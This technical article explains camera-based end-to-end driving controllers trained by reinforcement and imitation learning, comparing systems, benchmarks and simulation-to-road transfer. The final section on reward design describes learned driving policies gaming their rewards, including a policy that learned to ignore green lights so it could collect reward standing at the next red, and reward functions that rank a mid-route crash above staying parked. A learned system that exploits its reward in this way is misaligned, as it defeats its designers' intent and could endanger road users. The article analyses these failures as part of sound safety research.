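# Deep reinforcement learning for driving from camera images: interpretability and safety

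## How a learned controller turns images into steering and acceleration

An end-to-end controller is a driving system trained as a whole to turn sensor input into controls or a planned path. In camera-based systems, the input is mostly video from the front of the car. One neural network does the work that older designs divide among separate programs for detecting objects, predicting their movement, planning a way past them and operating the pedals. The two main training methods are imitation learning, in which the network learns to copy recorded or simulated expert driving, and reinforcement learning, in which the network drives, nearly always in a simulator, and an algorithm adjusts it to earn a higher score. Reinforcement learning is called "deep" when the neural network has many layers. Many systems use both methods.

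Training produces a policy, a function that chooses an action from what the car observes. Its rules are encoded in a very large number of numerical weights rather than written by hand, which causes most of the difficulty in explaining such a controller or proving anything about it.

### One control step

*End-to-End Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Urban Driving using Implicit Affordances* (Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde, 2019) describes a controller simple enough to follow from input to output. It drives in CARLA, an open-source simulator of city traffic, using a single forward camera and making ten decisions per simulated second. It won the camera-only track of a public CARLA competition.

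For each decision, the software stacks the last four camera frames. Each frame is 288 by 288 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so the stack holds 995,328 numbers. An image encoder, here the standard 18-layer network ResNet-18, reduces them to 8,192 numbers called features. Another layer reduces the features to 1,024, and the system appends the four previous speed and steering values. Each of the six possible route instructions (follow the lane, turn left, turn right, go straight, change lane left, change lane right) has its own small output network.

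The output network for the current instruction produces one number per action, an estimate of how much reward will follow if the car takes that action. The coarser version has 36 actions, which combine nine steering positions with three throttle settings or the brake. A finer version has 27 steering positions and so 108 actions. The car carries out the action with the highest estimate, and the whole calculation runs again a tenth of a second later. Each run uses about 30 million weights to turn nearly a million input numbers into a choice of action.

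The controller receives a stack of four frames because a single image does not show movement. When Toromanoff and colleagues trained a version on single frames, it crossed about 29% of the test intersections, compared with 64% for the four-frame version, though they ran that experiment only once. Even four frames leave out a great deal, such as whatever is behind a parked van. The controller therefore never has access to the full state of the world, a condition called partial observation.

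### What an engineer can read in a modular system

A modular system splits the same job into separately built parts for perception, prediction, planning and control. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of Stanley, which won an American desert race for driverless vehicles in 2005 and whose software had around thirty modules. Engineers decide what each module passes to the next. Perception typically outputs a list of boxes, one around each detected object, and planning outputs a path. If the car brakes for no visible reason, someone can check the log to see whether perception detected an object that was not there or the planner mishandled a correct detection.

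The 8,192 features in the middle of an end-to-end controller have no such labels, and there isn't even a clear boundary between perceiving and steering. In *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016) describe Nvidia's steering network DAVE-2, which has five layers meant to extract features and three meant for control. They acknowledge that because the whole network is trained together, it is impossible to say which part does which.

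One reason to give up the readable log is that it leaves out information. Once perception has reduced a scene to boxes, everything outside them is lost, often including the detector's confidence. Tampuu and colleagues give the example of a hidden car at night, whose headlights may reflect off other objects and reveal it. A network with access to the pixels can learn to use that reflection, but it is missing from the list of object positions that a planner would receive.

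The other reason is that each part is trained for its own objective rather than for driving. A detector is scored on average precision over all objects, so a distant parked car counts as much as a cyclist two metres from the bumper. End-to-end training instead adjusts every weight to improve the driving. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes the same criticism of prediction modules, which may produce forecasts that the planner cannot use well.

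These are good arguments, but only about what training could achieve. Tampuu and colleagues say the network should learn the best internal representation provided it gets enough expert data or enough exploration. Defenders of modules reply that separate parts need fewer examples to reach a given reliability. A network that can learn to use a reflection can also learn to use a shadow that happened to accompany braking in its training data.

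The contrast has also become less stark. *End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2023) defines a system as end-to-end if training signals can flow through all of it, from raw sensor data to plan or controls. Several leading systems of this kind still produce object boxes or maps along the way. Toromanoff's encoder is a mild example. It first learned to label roads, obstacles and traffic lights, so a separate decoder can turn its features back into a labelled picture. But the policy receives only the features, and its actions need not depend on what the picture shows.

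### Copying a driver, and how small errors grow

Imitation learning came first. *ALVINN* (Pomerleau, 1989) describes a network that steered a modified Chevrolet van at Carnegie Mellon University. Its inputs were a camera image of 30 by 32 pixels, a laser range image of 8 by 32, and one number indicating whether the road was lighter or darker than its surroundings. These inputs fed 29 hidden units, which fed 45 outputs representing directions from sharp left to sharp right. Pomerleau trained the network on 1,200 simulated road images, each paired with the correct direction. It then steered the van along a 400-metre path through a wooded part of the campus at half a metre per second.

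DAVE-2 revived the idea with modern hardware. Bojarski and colleagues recorded about 72 hours of human driving and trained a network with 250,000 weights to reduce the squared difference between its steering and the driver's. The network controlled only the steering, and on a typical trip in New Jersey it did so about 98% of the time, excluding lane changes and turns from one road to another.

A well-known weakness of copying human drivers is that small errors can compound. Suppose the network's steering leaves the car pointing one degree off the lane's direction at 15 metres per second. In an open-loop test, which compares the network's outputs with a recording, this hardly matters because the next frame comes from the human's drive, where the car is back in the middle of the lane. In closed loop, where the policy's actions change the next camera image, the car drifts 26 centimetres sideways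 every second and is about a metre off centre after four seconds. The camera then shows a view from the edge of the lane, which a careful human driver almost never recorded, so the network's next output is likely to be worse and take the car further out.

Distribution shift is a difference between the situations in training and those in use. In this case, the policy itself causes the shift.

Pomerleau had already recognized that the network needed examples of recovering from mistakes as well as examples of good driving. Bojarski and colleagues found that without recovery examples the car slowly drifts off the road. They added images from two side cameras, along with artificially shifted and rotated images, and paired each with the steering that would bring the car back within two seconds. This works for staying in a lane, but simulating the camera view after a misjudged merge is much harder.

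DAgger is a more general remedy. The policy drives, an expert labels each situation the policy encounters with the action the expert would have taken, and training continues on those labels. Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026) argue in *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* that a procedure like this is necessary, because more recordings of ordinary human driving do not solve the problem.

### Learning from a score

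Reinforcement learning also trains the policy on situations that its own driving produces, but it needs no expert to supply the right answer. Shi, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAR*, set the problem up in the standard way. At each step *t* the policy receives an observation oₜ (camera image, speed, navigation information) and chooses an action aₜ. The simulator moves the world forward and returns a reward rₜ, the score for that step. Training tries to maximise the expected return, the sum of rewards over a drive with later ones marked down:

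R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, determines how much future rewards count when training the policy. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as an immediate one, and a reward fifty steps away counts about 0.5% as much.

The reward grades an action without revealing which action would have been better. The algorithm has to infer from the scores which actions to make more likely. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the most common estimate of the direction in which to change the network, called the policy gradient:

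ĝ = Ê[ ∇θ log πθ(aₜ | sₜ) · Âₜ ]

θ is the network's weights, and πθ(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability that the policy with those weights chooses action aₜ in state sₜ. (A car with a camera has to use its observation in place of the state.) ∇θ log πθ is the direction of weight change that raises the logarithm of this probability fastest. Âₜ is the estimated advantage, which is how much better things went after the action than the average for that situation. Ê is the average over the recorded steps, and ĝ is the resulting direction of weight change.

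If the car braked behind a bus and the return was higher than expected, the advantage is positive and the update makes braking there more likely. If the return was lower than expected, braking becomes less likely. This procedure is crude, because an action can be reinforced through good luck as well as good judgement, and a collision may result more from a decision thirty steps earlier than from the last one. Only averaging over a very large number of steps corrects for these errors, which is why the training takes place in simulators.

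The usual training algorithm is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Schulman and colleagues introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). Driving data are expensive to collect, so it helps to make several updates from each batch, but every update moves the policy further from the one that collected the batch. PPO divides each recorded action's probability under the new policy by its probability under the old one, then clips this ratio to the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε. If ε is 0.2, once a successful action has become 20% more probable than it was, the objective offers no further gain for raising its probability, though it doesn't strictly forbid a larger change. Clipping makes training steadier by discouraging large policy changes, but it does not limit how the car behaves.

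In *End-to-End Race Driving with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Jaritz, de Charette and colleagues (2018) trained a policy to drive in a rally video game from 84-by-84-pixel images. After 140 million steps, it averaged 73 kilometres per hour and hit something about five times per kilometre.

*Learning to Drive in a Day* (Kendall, Hawke and colleagues, 2018) tested the method in a real car, a small electric two-seater on 250 metres of private road. The reward was the distance covered before the safety driver took over. Learning from raw pixels took 35 attempts and 37 minutes. With a compressed version of the image it took 11 attempts and 15 minutes, after which the car drove the stretch without intervention. The demonstration was important, but the task was very easy, and Chen and colleagues point out that imitation learning had managed something similar three decades earlier. They also wrote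 that no controller trained end to end by reinforcement learning could compete with imitation. Results from 2026 show that this is no longer true, at least for policies that start from imitation and then improve by trial and error.

### Paths instead of pedals

Many current systems now output a planned path instead of steering and throttle. In CLEAR, the final command is five numbers: how far left or right the car should be at four fixed distances ahead, and a target speed. A controller that training does not alter converts these into a steering value and a single value for throttle or brake. Rowe and colleagues use a longer list of future positions and headings. The car follows the first part of the list, and the network then plans again from the next image.

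According to Chen and colleagues, a network that outputs pedal and wheel commands learns the quirks of one vehicle and may produce jerky sequences, whereas any car with a suitable controller can in principle follow a path. Outputting a path requires that extra controller, and they saw no clear difference in performance between the two approaches. Although a path doesn't show why the car is about to do something, it is useful for safety because an engineer can plot it over a map and a program can check it for collisions before the car moves.

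### Why it acted, what it will do, and whether that is safe enough

Discussions of these controllers often conflate three questions that need different evidence: why the controller acted as it did, what it will do in new situations, and whether its behaviour is safe enough for a given use. Toromanoff and colleagues reported a failure that shows how much these questions differ.

They tested their controller in simulated weather that it had not met in training. On empty roads, in the very town where it had learned to drive, it completed 36% of its routes, against 87% for a rival trained by imitation. Mostly it had not crashed. It had stopped and stayed put until time ran out. The encoder, which had learned from a fixed collection of images, was labelling the sun's reflection on the ground as a moving obstacle, and the policy braked as though a car stood ahead. (Trial and error in the policy,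 evidently, does not protect an encoder from distribution shift.)

The researchers could explain the action in this case partly because they could decode the encoder's features into labelled pictures. The explanation does not show how the same controller would respond to snow or to a lorry with a mirrored tank, which would take either tests in those conditions or a mathematical argument that covers them. It also does not show whether the car is safe enough. Halting for glare harms nobody on an empty simulated street but may cause a pile-up on a motorway. Judging safety therefore requires a stated place of use, an estimate of how often each failure happens there, and an agreed level of risk to compare it with.

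Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel (2024), in *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, argue that explanations can still contribute to safety analysis. The glare case supports this, because knowing the cause of a fault makes it clear what to repair. But finding one fault does not reveal how many remain. Conversely, a controller could in principle build up an excellent record over many millions of miles without anyone being able to explain why it brakes when it does.

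## Ways of training a camera-based driving policy with reinforcement learning

A camera policy needs new images at every step of its trial and error, and simulators render realistic streets slowly. Researchers have worked around this in several ways, which differ in where the policy is trained and, more importantly for safety, in how much of the controller is trained on the reward. "Trained with reinforcement learning" can describe an entire network, a small correction to a network trained by imitation, or a policy that takes no camera input.

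### Learning directly from pixels

The rally-game controller that Jaritz and colleagues published in 2018 is the purest example of learning to drive from images by trial and error. A small network with a memory of earlier frames turned each picture and the car's speed into one of 32 combinations of steering, throttle, brake and handbrake. Trial and error set every weight between the image and the controls, so the network has no labelled intermediate outputs to inspect. It trained on nine copies of the game running in parallel, on three tracks totalling 29.6 kilometres. When the car always went back to the start line after a crash, it did better on the training tracks but worse on unfamiliar ones than when it restarted at random checkpoints.

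This approach was harder to apply to city traffic, which needs a larger network. Toromanoff and colleagues trained their image encoder on labelled images rather than on the reward. Even so, their training took about 50 million steps over 57 days, according to *Raw2Drive* (Yang, Jia and colleagues, 2025), and the results were far behind those of imitation-trained systems of the time. Kendall and colleagues had the same difficulty on a small scale, since their real car learned much more slowly from raw pixels than from a compressed image.

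A reward is a single number that carries very little information about how to adjust millions of image-processing weights. Rowe and colleagues trained a small image network twice in the same simulator, once by reinforcement learning and once by DAgger with an already trained policy as the expert. DAgger reached a given driving score in roughly one three-thousandth of the steps that reinforcement learning needed. Most later systems therefore don't use the reward to train the layers that process images. However, Xiaomi EV's *DriveZero* (2026) mentions Pictura, a recent system that renders images fast enough to try training those layers with the reward again.

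### Practising in reconstructions of real streets

In *RAD*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained their policy in copies of real streets, which look more realistic than streets in a game engine. From 2,000 hours of human driving, they selected 4,305 clips of dense traffic with a high risk of collision. They turned each clip into a separate scene using 3D Gaussian splatting, a technique that represents a place as a cloud of small coloured blobs and can render it from viewpoints the original camera never occupied. If the policy steers half a metre further left than the human did, it still receives an image from its new position.

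Gao and colleagues trained the policy in three stages. The network first learned from labels to output a map of the lanes and a list of other road users with their likely movements. Its planning layers then learned to imitate the human drivers. In the third stage, they trained the policy with reinforcement learning in 3,968 of the scenes, with one step of imitation for every four of reinforcement learning.

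The policy collided in 8.9% of the 337 held-out scenes, or about 30. When the last stage of training used imitation alone, it collided in 22.9%, or about 77, and with reinforcement learning alone, in 14.3%. This is fairly good evidence that reinforcement learning added something that imitation had not, because the comparison keeps the network and the recorded driving the same.

However, this evidence comes from a limited kind of practice. Other vehicles in these scenes only repeat their recorded movements, so a car behind will not brake if the policy slows down unexpectedly. The rendered images usually become noisy far from the human driver's path, so an attempt ends when the car strays too far from it. As a result, the policy never practises recovering from a large mistake. Gao and colleagues add that the reconstructions are still poor for pedestrians and in low light.

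During the reinforcement stage, the layers that produce the lane map and the list of road users were frozen, and the reward changed only the planning layers and a second image encoder. An inspector can therefore still read the map and the list in the same form as before. But the planning layers also receive unlabelled features from the second encoder, so a correct map does not prove that the car braked because of anything on it.

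### Practising in a learned model of traffic

A world model is a network that predicts what will happen next if the car takes a given action. Once it is accurate enough, the policy can train on its predictions, which takes much less computation than running a simulator. But video from several cameras is very hard to predict, and most of the detail in it, such as leaves, clouds and shop signs, is irrelevant to driving.

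Yang and colleagues worked around this problem by training two world models. They trained the first on privileged data (exact information from the simulator, here a bird's-eye map of lanes and vehicles), together with a policy that drives inside it. They then trained the second on camera images, pushing its internal state, step by step, towards that of the privileged model in the same scene. They trained the camera policy inside the camera model, while running the privileged model in parallel on the same actions to supply the rewards.

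Without this last arrangement, when the camera model also had to learn to predict the reward and the end of each drive, the driving score on ten test routes fell from 83.5 to 34.5. (The driving score in CARLA is the percentage of the route that the car completes, multiplied by a factor that shrinks with every infraction.) The researchers attribute the drop to the fact that neighbouring frames may look almost identical even when the reward changes abruptly between them, as it does at the moment of a collision.

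The usual test for such systems is Bench2Drive, a set of 220 CARLA routes about 150 metres long, each with one difficult situation such as a merge or an emergency stop. A route counts as a success if the car finishes in time without a traffic violation. Raw2Drive succeeded on 50.2% of the routes, while the best imitation-trained system in the same comparison succeeded on 35.0%. Think2Drive, an earlier reinforcement-trained policy that receives privileged data even during the test, succeeded on 85.4%. Much of the difficulty therefore seems to lie in working out from images the information that Think2Drive gets directly from the simulator.

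In Raw2Drive, the reward trained the policy, while the camera encoder learned from alignment with the privileged model. A decoder can turn the camera model's internal state into a bird's-eye map, so an inspector can check which vehicles that state represents. As in RAD, this shows what information is available to the policy, but not which information it uses.

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PerlAD*, gave reinforcement learning a smaller task still. Their planner learns the path by imitation and the speed by trial and error. For each recorded moment, the network processes the recorded images and proposes a path, and the training program tries out 32 sampled speeds along it. A simulation without any pictures plays out the next two seconds, with boxes for vehicles, and a learned model predicts how other drivers would respond. (The reward also slightly affects which of eight candidate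 paths the network prefers.)

On ten test routes, PerlAD's driving score rose from 32.8 to 65.0 when it learned speed by reward instead of imitation. The finished system succeeded on 57.3% of the Bench2Drive routes, more than Raw2Drive, although it never drove in CARLA during training. It trained on recordings of Think2Drive, so the path it imitates comes from a policy that was itself trained by reinforcement learning. PerlAD is easier to inspect than most of these systems because it outputs its path, speed, detected road users and their predicted movements separately. If the car follows a sensible path too fast, an inspector can tell that the reward-based training of speed is the part to examine.

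### Correcting a policy that can already drive

CLEAR, which Shi and colleagues published in July 2026, starts from a vision-language model, a network pretrained on pictures and text, with about a billion weights. The researchers first trained it on 3.1 million samples of expert driving to output a path and a speed. They then froze both its image encoder and its language model. Reinforcement learning trained only a small additional network, which receives the frozen model's features and proposed plan and outputs a correction:

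yᵢ = clip(ŷᵢ + Δyᵢ), for i = 1 to 4

v = clip(v̂ + Δv)

Here ŷᵢ are the four sideways positions in the imitated plan, v̂ is the speed in that plan, and Δyᵢ and Δv are the learned corrections. The clip function keeps each result within a fixed range.

Collecting enough training data was mostly an engineering problem. A single CARLA simulator uses about 6 gigabytes of graphics memory, crashes often, and competes with the driving model for memory if both run on the same graphics processor. Shi and colleagues ran two simulators on each of 32 older graphics processors, ran the driving model on eight newer ones, and connected the two groups over a network. The 64 simulators produced 100 million samples in about six days.

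The main test was longest6 v2, a set of 36 CARLA routes, each one to two kilometres long with fast traffic and between 5 and 21 staged hazards. The model failed on every route before the reinforcement learning stage and succeeded on nine (25%) afterwards. Its average route completion rose from 21% to 47%, and its driving score rose from 18.4 to 39.9.

The amount of training seems to have been decisive. The policy failed on every route after 10 million samples, succeeded on five after 40 million, and succeeded on nine after 100 million. The number of samples per update also increased between these runs, so the comparison does not separate the two effects. When reinforcement learning controlled the steering and pedals directly instead of correcting a path, the policy succeeded on seven routes.

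The gain nearly disappears on Bench2Drive. SimLingo, an imitation-trained controller with the same underlying vision-language model as one version of CLEAR, succeeded on 67.3% of the routes, and that version of CLEAR succeeded on 68.2%. CLEAR was much better at giving way (69.0% against 53.3%) but much worse with traffic signs (67.9% against 82.5%). A plausible reason for the difference between the two benchmarks is that small errors have little time to compound over Bench2Drive's 150-metre routes, which leaves less for closed-loop training to correct. Because the reinforcement stage did not improve everything, someone who had approved the imitation-trained version for its handling of signs would have to test the car again after that stage.

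CLEAR is unusually easy to inspect in one respect, because an engineer can plot the imitated plan beside the corrected one at any step and see exactly what reinforcement learning changed. Shi and colleagues show a case where the imitated plan led to a crash and the corrected one followed the traffic smoothly. An engineer cannot tell from the plot why reinforcement learning changed the plan as it did. The frozen model can also produce text about driving, but the researchers turned this off during the reinforcement stage to save computation.

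### Teachers without cameras

Another solution is to limit reinforcement learning to a policy that does not use cameras. This policy, the privileged teacher, learns from exact data, such as the positions of all vehicles. Distillation then trains a camera policy, the student, to reproduce the teacher's outputs. Roach, an early example, used reinforcement learning to train a teacher in CARLA and distilled it into a policy with a single camera. Later work has used the method on a much larger scale, because a network that processes a list of positions is small and fast.

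The teacher in Gigapixel, a system Rowe and colleagues published in June 2026, has 2.7 million weights. It trained by self-play for 25 billion steps in scenes from nuPlan, a collection of recorded real drives. In self-play, copies of one policy control all the vehicles, so the surrounding traffic reacts and becomes more skilful during training.

The researchers built the student a simulator that draws vehicles as plain boxes and lanes as flat strips, and runs at about 50,000 steps per second on one graphics processor. The student drives using these crude images for 150 million steps. For each situation it reaches, the teacher starts from the same position and supplies a path for the student to copy.

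Rowe and colleagues then adapted the student to real photographs. They paired camera images with box drawings of the same moments and retrained only the perception layers, keeping the planning layers frozen, until a photograph produced nearly the same features as the drawing. In a simpler version of the system, leaving out this feature matching cut the HUGSIM benchmark score from 33.2 to 18.5.

HUGSIM reconstructs real scenes from four public datasets by Gaussian splatting and lets a policy drive through them in closed loop. Its score, out of 100, combines the distance covered with the quality of the driving. Gigapixel scored 38.5, and the same network trained on human driving scored 35.7. In the hardest scenes, where other vehicles try to cause collisions, Gigapixel scored 21.6 and the human-trained version 32.5. Rowe and colleagues explain that the human-trained version tends to drive fast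 and so outruns its attackers, while Gigapixel gives way and gets stuck. The average speeds at collision support this explanation, at 1.95 metres per second for Gigapixel and 5.27 for the human-trained version.

Xiaomi EV, the electric-car arm of the Chinese company Xiaomi, published DriveZero in September 2026. Its teacher, DriveRL, practices driving in simulation without images, and a student learns from it using camera images. DriveRL trained for about 21 hours on 96 graphics processors, in up to 196,608 simulated worlds at once. It started from random weights and never copied a human, although recorded drives supplied the starting scenes and the goals. The student receives images from four cameras and never drives during training. For each recorded moment, DriveRL plans a path for the next four seconds, and the student learns to include a similar path among 64 candidates. A second part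 of the student's network rates the candidates and picks the best.

Both systems train only the teacher with reinforcement learning, and the camera policy that would control the car learns to imitate it. The teacher is easier to inspect than the camera policy because its inputs are a readable list of road users, lanes and traffic lights. DriveRL also estimates future reward separately for each term of the reward, so an engineer can see whether a low estimate reflects an expected collision or only slow progress.

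But findings about the teacher may not hold for the student. Suppose a pedestrian stands behind a parked van. The teacher receives the pedestrian's position and slows down, while the student receives only an image of the van and is trained to slow down too. The student may learn to slow down for all vans or, if most vans in the data hide nobody, for none. Rowe and colleagues acknowledge that when something blocks the camera's view, the student may be unable to recover the information the teacher acted on.

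Yang and colleagues found that a policy learned inside the privileged world model did not transfer fully to the camera model, even though they had trained the camera model's internal states to match the privileged model's. The policy scored 58.4 on ten routes when run unchanged on the camera model, and 83.5 after further training on it.

Copying a good teacher does not always work better than copying human drivers. In a smaller version of DriveZero, students scored 93.6 on the NAVSIM benchmark after copying the paths of the teacher, DriveRL, and 93.9 after copying human ones. They reached 94.4 only when Xiaomi EV also had DriveRL drive towards alternative goals in the same scenes, for instance by taking a different route. Recordings cannot provide these alternatives.

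An engineer can display all 64 of the student's candidate paths with their predicted ratings for collisions, progress and comfort. But the student predicts these ratings from images, so if it misses a cyclist, it will give a good rating to the path that hits the cyclist.

### How 25% and 95.3 can both be right

The full version of DriveZero scored 95.3 on NAVSIM, where the human driver scores 94.8. Two months earlier, the best car on longest6 v2 failed on three routes out of four. Either result alone gives a very misleading impression of the field.

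NAVSIM tests policies on recorded real drives. The policy receives the camera images from one moment and outputs a single plan for the next four seconds. A simple simulation moves the car along the plan while the other road users repeat their recorded movements. The policy gets no new images during this time, so it cannot correct its mistakes or add to them. Researchers call this a pseudo-closed-loop test.

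The score for each scene has the form:

score = no collision × stays on the road × (5 × progress + 5 × time to collision + 2 × comfort) / 12

The human driver gets full marks for safety but 87.5 for progress, which accounts for nearly all of the shortfall (12.5 × 5/12, or about 5.2 points). DriveZero beats the human by getting further in four seconds, which gives it 92.5 for progress. It does slightly worse on each safety measure, with 99.2 for avoiding collisions, 99.4 for staying on the road and 97.3 for time to collision, compared with the human's 100 on all three. Xiaomi EV shows scenes in which the human hesitates although the road is clear. In those scenes, the extra progress may well be good driving.

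DriveZero's half-point lead over the human is hard to interpret because the comparison favours each of them in some way. The human's perfect safety is partly an artefact, since the recorded traffic was reacting to that same human. DriveZero learned to rate its candidate paths on the components of the score used in the comparison. It also needed 237,000 additional simulated scenes to reach 95.3, and without them it scored 94.8, level with the human.

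| Benchmark | Task | Do the policy's actions change the next image? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAVSIM | Plan four seconds from one recorded moment | No | DriveZero: 95.3 out of 100 |
| HUGSIM | Drive through reconstructed real scenes | Yes | DriveZero: 46.6 out of 100 |
| Bench2Drive | Drive about 150 metres past one hazard in CARLA | Yes | CLEAR: 69.5% of routes |
| longest6 v2 | Drive 1–2 kilometres past 5–21 hazards in CARLA | Yes | CLEAR: 25% of routes |

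The HUGSIM result is the most informative one here because it comes from the same DriveZero network that scored 95.3. When the car's own plans affected what happened next, the network scored 46.6 on average, with 81.9 in the easy scenes and 24.7 in the hard ones. This was still the best result on the benchmark. Part of the drop may be because the reconstructed images looked unfamiliar to the network, which Xiaomi EV did not adapt to them.

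Long routes are also hard to complete because each hazard adds another chance of failure. If a car gets past each hazard with probability 0.87, and the hazards are independent, it gets past ten in a row with probability 0.87¹⁰, or about 0.25. A policy with a 25% success rate may therefore handle most hazards correctly.

Yang and colleagues also argue that long routes are a poor test. On official CARLA routes of seven to ten kilometres, Raw2Drive's driving score was only 4.1, and even Think2Drive, which uses privileged data, scored 43.8. Penalties accumulate over such a distance, and one blocked road early on ends the attempt before the car's other skills can be tested. They are right that it is hard to judge skill in any particular manoeuvre from the score, but people do drive ten kilometres, so reliability over that distance matters too. To get past ten hazards 99% of the time, a car has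 to handle each one 99.9% of the time, and 220 short routes are too few to tell whether it does.

CLEAR and DriveZero cannot be compared directly because they have no test in common. Shi and colleagues reported no NAVSIM score, and Xiaomi EV reported no CARLA score.

### From the simulator to the road

A policy trained in a simulator encounters different images, vehicle physics and surrounding drivers on real roads. Most work so far has addressed the difference in images. Jaritz and colleagues ran their rally network on real driving videos and found that it transferred to some extent, but the test was open-loop, so the network did not control a car.

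CLEAR was tested in a similar way on nuScenes, a collection of real drives. Its planned paths were on average 0.49 metres from the human driver's, although all its driving data came from CARLA. The best system trained on nuScenes averaged 0.59 metres, but had a lower collision rate, at 0.18% against CLEAR's 0.30%. Shi and colleagues say that transfer to real cars still needs investigation, which seems right because this test cannot show how errors build up.

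PerlAD could in principle avoid the problem of artificial images, because it trains on recordings and doesn't need to render anything. This advantage remains untested, because the recordings in the published experiments came from the CARLA simulator. DriveZero's student trains on real photographs but never practises driving. Gigapixel's planning layers practised extensively, but in a simulated world of boxes without debris, unusual obstacles, bad weather or changing light. Retraining the perception layers afterwards can teach them to map a photograph of a known kind of object to familiar features, but it cannot give the planning layers experience with obstacles that were missing from the simulator, such as a fallen ladder.

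Vehicle physics has had less attention. RAD and DriveRL both calculate the car's movement with a bicycle model, which treats the car as having one front and one rear wheel and leaves out skidding. This model is reasonable for slow driving on dry roads but doubtful for an emergency stop on ice.

Other drivers are especially hard to simulate. By default, DriveRL trained among vehicles that followed simple rules or replayed recorded movements. For the version meant for a real car, Xiaomi EV used self-play, reasoning that scripted traffic does not respond as real drivers do. This made little difference on the nuPlan benchmark. Xiaomi EV attributes the result to nuPlan's own scripted traffic, since skill in handling more natural behaviour earns no extra points there. If so, good scores on such benchmarks are weak evidence of how well a policy handles the interactions that matter most in a city.

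For the real-car version, the engineers added recorded outputs of the car's own perception software, including its errors, to the training data and varied the simulated conditions widely. They then installed DriveRL in a small fleet and demonstrated it driving in dense traffic on an urban road. The published account includes a video but does not report the mileage or the number of interventions by a safety driver. The trial shows that a policy trained without human demonstrations can handle real traffic for a while, but it cannot be used to estimate how often the policy would fail.

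The road test also involved only the teacher, DriveRL, and not the camera student. Separate modules for object detection, mapping and navigation gave DriveRL its list of vehicles, lanes and goals. The car was therefore a modular system with a reinforcement-trained planner, and its engineers could check the log to see what the planner had received. Xiaomi EV reports only benchmark results for the student. Commercial fleets have covered much greater distances, but their makers disclose little about how they train their systems. Of the systems described here, only Kendall and colleagues' has driven a real car, a small electric one, from camera images after learning by reinforcement.

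## What the reward function asks the car to do

Reinforcement learning pushes a policy towards whatever earns the highest return. If the reward measures the wrong things, more training can make the driving worse. Designers therefore have to express everything they want from a drive as one number per step, which researchers have often done badly.

### Why one number is hard to find

A car should reach its destination promptly, legally and comfortably, without hurting anyone. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) point out that these aims are measured in different units and that the people affected would weigh them differently. A passenger, a fleet owner and a cyclist in the next lane would probably disagree about how much saving ten seconds matters.

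Even one aim can be hard to measure. Suppose the reward for progress is the fraction of the route covered. A taxi service that always drops its passengers halfway gets the same average reward as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest in advance, though most passengers would prefer the second service. For collisions, the simplest choice is a flat penalty, but Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, object that this penalizes a minor bump as much as hitting a pedestrian at high speed. They also found that several published reward functions left out comfort.

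A reward function can also weight its terms badly. In 2019, Jianyu Chen, Yuan and Tomizuka trained a simulated car to drive round a roundabout, with a penalty of 10 for a collision and 0.1 for every tenth of a second. If something blocked the road permanently, waiting ten seconds would incur the same penalty as driving into it, and the collision would end the waiting. Abouelazm and colleagues warn of the same problem in progress rewards generally.

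Knox and colleagues suggest measuring every term of the reward in money, so that the terms can be added without arbitrary weights. Governments already put a price on small reductions in the risk of death, and in 2020 the US Department of Transportation used a figure of $11.6 million per life. But someone would still have to price a passenger's fright when the car brakes late. Knox and colleagues knew of no one who had trained a driving policy this way.

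### Extra reward for helpful behaviour

Much of the value of a drive depends on how it ends, but an untrained policy rarely reaches the end. Designers therefore often add rewards for behaviour they think will help, such as keeping to the middle of the lane. This practice, called reward shaping, speeds up learning by giving the policy more frequent feedback, but it can change which policy earns the most reward.

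For example, suppose a car receives a reward of 10 for arriving and 0.1 for every step it spends in the middle of the lane. If it stays in the middle of the lane and arrives after 300 steps, its total reward is 40. If it stands still in the middle of the lane for 1,000 steps, its total is 100. The designer meant the lane reward to encourage tidy driving, but it makes standing still score higher than arriving promptly.

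In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) found something similar when they retrained Roach, the reinforcement-trained teacher from CARLA. Roach's reward function rewards the car at every step for matching a desired speed, which is zero at a red light. Lights in CARLA are red most of the time, so a car that ignores a green light can soon receive the full reward for standing at the next red, with no risk of a collision. Early in training, the policy sometimes learned to do this. Many training runs later unlearned it, but the finished policy still slowed down as it approached green lights.

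Shaping can be done safely. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that a designer can rate every situation and pay the policy for each change in the rating without changing which policies are best. Over a whole drive, the changes add up to the final rating minus the initial one. If every drive ends with a rating of zero, the policy has no influence on this sum. (With a discount factor, the designer first multiplies each new rating by γ.)

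Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving, most of them from leading robotics and machine-learning venues, and judged that 13 used shaping. The shaping encouraged cars to overtake, steer straight or stay in their lane. A penalty for changing lanes also discourages the car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. Knox and colleagues examined eight of the 13 papers in detail, and none of the eight separated the shaping from the true reward or discussed whether the shaping was safe in Ng's sense.

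Eight research teams told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards, and all eight had adjusted them by trial and error until the policy drove acceptably. Trial and error probably catches the most blatant faults, but it also fits the reward to one algorithm and one length of training. Nobody knows what the same reward will produce with a larger network and longer training.

### Crashing halfway or staying parked

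Knox and colleagues also compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with one that never leaves its parking space. Seven of the nine reward functions for which they could calculate both returns gave the crash a higher return, though almost anyone would prefer that the car stay parked.

The camera-based controller of Toromanoff and colleagues used one of these seven reward functions. It gives up to 1 per step, mainly for driving at the right speed, and deducts 1 for a crash. Knox and colleagues assumed a one-kilometre trip at 30 kilometres per hour, which takes 1,200 steps. A car that completes the trip therefore receives 1,200, and one that crashes halfway receives 600 − 1 = 599. A car that stays parked receives 25, assuming the simulator ends the drive after ten seconds without movement.

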